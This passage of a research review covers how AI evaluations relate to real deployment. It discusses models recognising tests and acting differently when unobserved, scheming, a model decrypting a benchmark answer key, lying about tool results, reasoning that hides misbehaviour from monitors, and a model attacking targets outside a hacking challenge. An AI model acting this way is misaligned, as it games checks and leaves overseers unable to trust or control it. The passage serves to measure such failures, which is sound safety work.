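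Most of the cues in the detector's reasoning were obvious, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The production sample excluded traffic from OpenAI's API and from Codex, its coding agent. Requests for code files may be more common in that traffic, so the contrast could be smaller for a deployment that includes coding agents. In some of the production conversations labelled as evaluations, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

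### Recognition that models don't mention

Detectors measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not notice the test while working on a task. Monitors that read its reasoning can miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

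The trend in verbalised awareness is not uniform either. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that such awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, using a different method to interpret activations, found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

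*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness in six open models. The probes distinguished tests from real use in all six, but their scores on individual prompts barely correlated with whether the model mentioned being tested. For most of the models, a random direction in the activations did about as well.

The rate of verbalised awareness depends on how researchers grade it. Heidari and colleagues had a language model score each response from 0 to 3 and told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. For the trained versions of the open model Olmo 3, about 3% to 6% of responses scored above zero. When they rescored the same responses from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero. Rates from different developers are therefore hard to compare unless the developers use the same grader and instructions.

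Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where the right answer was known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations using ten probes and two other kinds of method, but none worked reliably.

The symbol results also show that prompts can be far from ordinary chat by Kaur's measures without looking like a test to a model. When the trained model was told that it belonged to the family of models that use the symbol, it added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, 14.8% on real conversations from WildChat, another public dataset, and only 5.0% on HarmBench. The original Qwen model mentioned that a prompt might be meant as an evaluation in 14.0% of HarmBench responses and 9.5% of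 WildChat responses, a fairly small difference. Real users also send harmful requests, so a bare harmful request isn't strong evidence of a test.

### Why recognition alone does not make a test misleading

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition does no harm to the result. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its failure rate in those runs, and b its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is

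r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If a equals b, r has no effect. If they differ and the model treats deployment like an unrecognised test, b is the rate that matters to users.

Suppose the measured failure rate is 1.4%, as in the example of 1,000 test prompts, and the model recognises 98.9% of the runs as tests. It could fail all of the remaining 1.1% without exceeding 1.4% overall, so b could be anything from 0 to 100%. This is the same support gap as before, but for unrecognised tests instead of agentic tasks. The example assumes that a model recognises a test as often while working on it as when asked later, which probably overstates r.

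Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like ones. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit for deployment is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit.

They also prove that an average score over both kinds of context cannot reveal the differential. With equal numbers of each, a model that behaves well in every test-like context and badly in every deployment-like one averages 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both. Evaluators therefore have to measure the two kinds of context separately.

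### The safety validity gap

Nayan and colleagues measure the change in behaviour with the safety validity gap:

gap = |S₁ − S₂|

S₁ and S₂ are the values of the same safety measure, such as the refusal rate, for the same tasks in two contexts, one more test-like than the other. The absolute value hides which is larger, so the paper recommends also reporting the signed difference, which shows whether the test makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

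DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was first given 2,587 pairs of prompts, with each pair presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% for the real versions to 10.7% for the hypothetical ones. Compliance barely changed, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether an evaluator measures refusals or compliance.

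They then added different framings to 200 HarmBench requests and tested 35 models. Average compliance was 18.0% without any framing, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Both framings lowered compliance by 5 to 6 points, with only one point between them. Both may have made the models more cautious by raising the stakes, so these averages are weak evidence that models behave better because they recognise a test.

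Some models changed much more. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 points, while describing it as real or graded lowered one model's compliance by up to 44 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 had statistically significant effects when a language model graded the responses, but only one did when grading used keyword matching. On harmless prompts, where compliance should not have changed, the average difference was 0.14 points.

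Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, even after adjusting for model size. If better recognition always led to larger changes in behaviour, we would expect these models to be more affected.

### What recognition changes

Tests for scheming provide the most worrying evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes work by his organisation, Apollo Research, in which models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from their reasoning, and less when researchers inserted such thoughts. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness explains at least part of the apparent benefit of anti-scheming training reported in a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo. How much of the benefit would remain in real use is unknown, because the researchers did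 not repeat the tests under deployment conditions.

Similarly, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress verbalised awareness, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it.

Results on ordinary safety benchmarks conflict. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Aranguri and Bloom in which awareness of being tested made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. They also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found little effect on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) mentions another study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%.

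Part of the disagreement may come from treating all evaluation awareness as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that treat the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions from remarks that treat it as a test of its limits. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind. A change in the mix could therefore alter the safety result even if the overall rate of awareness stayed constant.

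Recognizing an evaluation may also affect models in opposite directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a blog post, tested a system prompt telling models that safety researchers would review their responses. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by about 34 points, while Qwen3-235B's rose by 22. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. The prompt may also have given Claude a reason to think that answering was harmless, so the result does not isolate the effect of recognizing an evaluation.

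Nayan and colleagues altered Llama 3.1 8B's activations instead of changing the wording. Shifting the activations towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 7.5 points, and shifting them towards "deployment" lowered it by about the same amount. Random changes had no such effect. If this model recognises a test, its measured failure rate could therefore be higher than its failure rate in use.

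Capability results can also be misleading when a model recognizes the test. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and decrypted the answer key. Heidari and colleagues report two successes and 16 further attempts across 1,266 problems, so the direct effect on the score was small. Repeating the test without web access to the answers would be an easy fix, but it is harder to find out how a model schemes when it believes nobody is watching.

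Models can still behave differently in tests and deployment after mentions of evaluation are removed from their reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use a particular Python feature more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the reasoning until no detected mention of evaluation remained. One model still used the feature 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another used it 65 points more often. Because the researchers had trained this difference into the models, the experiment shows that such hidden changes in behaviour are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

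The evidence does not support a standard correction for evaluation awareness, such as adding five points to every failure rate. An evaluator has to measure the effect for each model and behaviour. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its output referred to being evaluated so often that the results were not reliable.

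### More realistic tests

Another approach is to make tests harder for models to recognise, which reduces the need to know how recognition affects behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares its method, DISH, with the existing auditing tool Petri on 24 coding-agent scenarios. When five target models judged which of two transcripts looked more realistic, they chose the DISH transcript between 62% and 82% of the time. This is an improvement over Petri, but DISH tests could still be easy to tell from real use.

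*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares tests with real sessions. Each test continues a real session, and a judge sees it next to an unrelated real one. The paper measures how often the judge mistakes the test for the real session. The original sessions go through the same comparison, and any drop in the rate from originals to continuations shows how much realism was lost. Ten of the 30 comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify a test simply because the model misbehaves in it.

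## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasts checked after release

A developer with a popular product can shrink the distance between a benchmark and real traffic by testing the next model on what people recently asked the current one. Williams and colleagues do this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write a new final reply, and count how often the new replies break the rules or mislead the user. The evaluation distribution is then already close to the deployment distribution, so nobody has to estimate density ratios from text.

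The count is also a forecast that OpenAI can compare with real traffic after release. The comparison shows how much the remaining distance matters for failure rates.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a "prefix", and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
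3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of failure categories, freeze the grading instructions, and record the share of replies in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare.

The new model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. The simulation can therefore miss problems that build up as a user and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

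Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content such as harassment or extremism, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

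The data exclude API and Codex traffic, business accounts, and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts have a support gap for these uses.

### Did it predict the direction of change?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older "challenging prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests exist for nine of the content categories. In those categories, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the correct direction for about 84% of the changes by a factor of at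 least 1.5.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10, a gap of only two cases. Recording no failures is still a real weakness, because the test missed a rise in extremist content in production from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

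These predictions compare a simulated new model with a simulated old one, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out, which doesn't happen when the simulation forecasts exact rates. For hate speech, the simulation underestimated the rate for both models but correctly predicted an increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

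### Did it predict the rates?

Forecasts generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the true rate. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or 6.67 per 100,000.

The hardest baseline to beat was the assumption that each failure would stay as common as with the previous model. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

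| Failure | Simulation forecast | "No change" forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation scored better than the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat "no change", but the result did not support this (p = 0.66). In six of nine categories, the simulation beat rate estimates derived from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047).

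The scoring rule, which measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed count, gives most weight to common failures. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts was about 70 times its gain on extremism, where its forecast was closer. A few categories therefore decided the outcome, and the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Other summary measures also show little difference between the simulation and the "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. The median error, calculated from the published rates, is a factor of about 1.5 for both. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates across all the models studied. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". Fabricated facts are over a hundred times as common as some other failures, so any forecast that separates common failures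 from rare ones will correlate well.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. Its forecast was closer to the true rate than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation, because "no change" is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. The simulation predicted a change that large in eight categories, and its forecast was closer than "no change" in four of them.

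### How blind were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

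After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the baselines. One was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made both baselines stronger. The comparison with the "no change" baseline went from slightly favouring the simulation (p = 0.20) to slightly favouring the baseline. The team published all versions and says the simulation's advantage over the challenging-prompts baseline should not count as confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

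### An error band from past errors

Past forecast errors can set an error band, as in split conformal prediction. The 20 errors for GPT-5.4 serve as the calibration scores. A 90% band uses the 19th smallest error (0.9 × 21, rounded up), which is a factor of about 3.5. A 95% band uses the 20th smallest, which is the largest error, a factor of 21.

A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 would then have a 90% band from about 3 to 35 and a 95% band from about 0.5 to 210. The "no change" forecast has a wider 90% band (a factor of 4.7 in either direction) but a far narrower 95% band (a factor of about 5). These bands assume that the next model's errors resemble those for GPT-5.4. They are rough because they are based on only 20 errors from a single release, and the 95% band depends entirely on one category.

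### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another simulation, in which the model answered prefixes from its own real conversations.

| Error | Rates compared | What differs |
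|---|---|---|
| Environment | GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in production | The simulated conditions |
| Prefix | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | The conversations |
| Full forecast | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in production | Both |

As ratios, the first two errors multiply to give the third:

forecast / actual = (forecast / simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations / actual)

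Williams and colleagues found that the error from the simulated environment and the error from using old conversations can partly cancel. Suppose the actual rate is 20 per 100,000, the simulation on new conversations gives 10, and the forecast from old conversations is 15. The environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that either error is small.

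The prefix error measures the effect of a changed mix of inputs directly, without embeddings or density ratios. It was fairly small, and with a perfect simulated environment the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Changes in the conversations can explain a factor of at most 2.5, so the environment must account for the remaining factor of at least 8.

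Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since corrected. Calculator hacking is a specific way of using a tool, so it probably depends more than harassment does on how the simulation presents that tool.

The environment error is easier to address before a release because a developer can simulate the current model on its own conversations and compare the result with its known production rates. The prefix error depends on conversations that haven't happened yet. More recent prefixes might reduce it, because failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the product, such as new system prompts.

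There is less evidence that the method can find new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. It was the only new misalignment in the traffic studied, and it was an easy case because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, though OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

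### Old public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a dataset of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from a different group of users, and using them made the average error about 40% larger. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

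A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that across five OpenAI models, 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. A prediction of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a true rate of 1 or 100. That accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a model meets a precise limit.

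WildChat prompts also led GPT-5.1 to calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in production. The models in the original conversations predate this behaviour, so old prompts can reveal a new failure if the cause lies in the new model.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agentic use, such as lying about tools, as for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless the two figures use different kinds of average. Still, it is plausible that the forecasts were worse for agentic categories, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

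Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because the grader needs to see the reasoning to tell whether a confident answer conceals doubt.

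Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, which tests for more serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). They caution that both methods may mostly measure common failures and general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although using another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the order.

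An outside evaluator can therefore use WildChat to compare models and get a rough idea of how common ordinary chat failures are, but can't calculate the error band, because that requires production rates that only the developer has. The published errors are for OpenAI's models, tested on conversations with earlier ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies, and encourage those companies to run the same check.

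### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on earlier actions or on files and servers that have since changed. Evaluators can't safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it could cause the damage they want to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids:

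- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, OpenAI showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was simulated on its own sessions, misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

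A result near 50% shows that this particular judge could not tell the difference. Later tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and newer models as the agents, and the simulated session won only about 42% of the time. The judge, the agent and the sessions all changed, so the drop does not necessarily mean the simulator got worse.

A realistic simulation also includes tool failures. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation in which every tool works would probably make an agent look safer than it is. A simulator with access to the original session can reproduce the failures that occurred in it.

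The digital bank Nubank uses a looser form of simulation for its customer-service agents, described in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). The agent chooses its own tool calls but gets synthetic responses in the correct format. Running 100 simulated sessions takes under ten minutes and has revealed problems such as failed tool calls. The simulated failure rates don't need to be accurate, because Nubank uses the results to screen changes during development and still bases deployment decisions on outcomes with real customers.

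### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 0.056% of replies would break the harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. The card also described the method as experimental, with estimates that sometimes had significant biases.

OpenAI did not carry out the planned check of these forecasts. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it explains that it had changed the simulation so much that GPT-5.5's production rates were no longer fully comparable with the forecasts. OpenAI could improve the method and still validate it by keeping a frozen copy of the old measurement procedure, but it would have to run two procedures for a while.

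The same card reports a median environment error of 1.5 times when GPT-5.5 is simulated on its own conversations. It also predicts small changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, including 10% less concealed uncertainty. A change that small is detectable only if the simulation's bias is nearly the same for both models. OpenAI tested for changes at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

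For coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use within OpenAI then showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging evidence from a harder setting than chat, although both measurements came from OpenAI's staff and relied on automated monitors.

For the next model, the simulation predicted a decrease instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%. This interval accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the simulation or the grading.

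Grading is a particular concern for Astra because the monitor relies on the model's reasoning. The same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, so part of the reduction could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Mentions of being evaluated also appeared in 9.6% of Astra's simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. Excluding the tasks where either model's sessions contained such mentions gave a similar reduction of 57%, but this can't correct for unmentioned awareness of being evaluated.

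### What old conversations leave out

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, a situation unlikely to arise in employees' coding tasks. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real case could differ. Even so, a low failure rate on typical work does not rule out a high one in an unusual setting. OpenAI describes its simulation as a complement to adversarial testing.

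New features cause a similar problem. If a developer gives a model access to users' bank accounts, people will start asking it to make payments, and no earlier conversation will include such a request. The prefix error of at most 2.5 times applies to the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which people used in much the same product. The error could be larger for a release that changes what people can ask a model to do.

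A developer could write prompts for the new feature, or release it to a small group first and use that group's conversations as prefixes. Early users may not be typical, but their conversations would provide some data on the new kind of use. The developer could then report a separate forecast for the feature, with a wider error band than for ordinary chat.

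## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

OpenAI's simulation can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million responses could happen hundreds of times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

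A test can miss rare failures even if its prompts are a perfect random sample of real use. In that case, every density ratio is 1, so reweighting changes nothing. Deployment contains far more prompts than the test did, so the evaluator has to extrapolate from a small number to a large one.

### What zero failures show

If a model fails on each prompt independently with probability p, it passes all n prompts in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a null result is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

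(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a failure rate below that bound could still fail many times in deployment. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. It would have a 12% chance of passing all 2,100 prompts in the largest test suite in Kaur's review.

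Kaur also gives a formula for the number of prompts an evaluator needs. It compares an unacceptable failure rate p with an acceptable one, r · p. For a null result to multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by τ or less, the test needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

With p = 0.001, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the approximation gives 2.303 / 0.0005, or about 4,600 prompts. The table shows Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5, along with the number of prompts needed to keep the chance of a null result below 5%.

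| Goal | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the unacceptable rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The choice of τ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, τ should be 0.01.

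Finding no failures in testing is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Zero failures in 520 prompts lowers the odds of an unacceptable failure rate by a factor of about 14 if that rate is 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 if it is 0.1%.

### Prompts that share a template

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

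design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts then carry as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the reported bound with a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With 52 templates of ten prompts each and the same correlation, the bound is about 0.8%.

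Evaluators can also make this mistake with repeated responses to one prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. That number is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. Similarly, if an expert tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts one trial.

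### Estimating how much is still unseen

An evaluator may also want to know what share of traffic consists of kinds of input that a sample missed. The Good-Turing estimate of this share is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. I. J. Good published it in 1953, from work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park that *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces to wartime code breaking.

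If we remove one conversation from the sample at random, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when it was the only one of its kind. The share of conversations that are the only one of their kind in the sample therefore estimates the chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind.

Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 random conversations by kind and finds 120 that are the only one of their kind. The estimated share of conversations whose kinds are missing from the sample is 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%, or about 12,000 of the next million. A test that used this sample would therefore have an estimated support gap of 1.2%. The missing kinds add between 0 and about 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

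The estimate has an error band of its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the error bound is 5.1 percentage points, which raises the upper limit from 1.2% to 6.3%. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller. With a million conversations, the bound falls to 0.5 points.

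The estimate depends on how the evaluator sorts the conversations into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates it. Using only a few broad kinds would probably reduce the estimate to zero. A single conversation also gives little evidence of how often a model fails on conversations of that kind, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to kinds that occur in the sample but too rarely for a reliable result.

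Good-Turing estimates hold only while traffic stays the same. A new product feature could push the share of new kinds far above 1.2%, and the old sample would not show the increase.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A null result shows only that no response failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) also measures how close each query came to causing a failure. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. A model might refuse a request in every test run and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it.

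The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than the evaluator tested:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The highest score among n queries should be about −(log n + b) / a.

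The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types as the sample grows. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the share of cases above a given score falls exponentially in the upper tail, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

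Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computation increases. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. The analogy makes the line plausible, but an evaluator can't work out from it how many queries to test before the line appears.

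This small example uses two points instead of ten. Among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). One query in 100 therefore reaches the first level, and one in 1,000 reaches the second. A tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the trend is a straight line in ψ, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining size.

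| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to the top scores. If the highest test probability had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

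Failures can also become likely even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk by sampling probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

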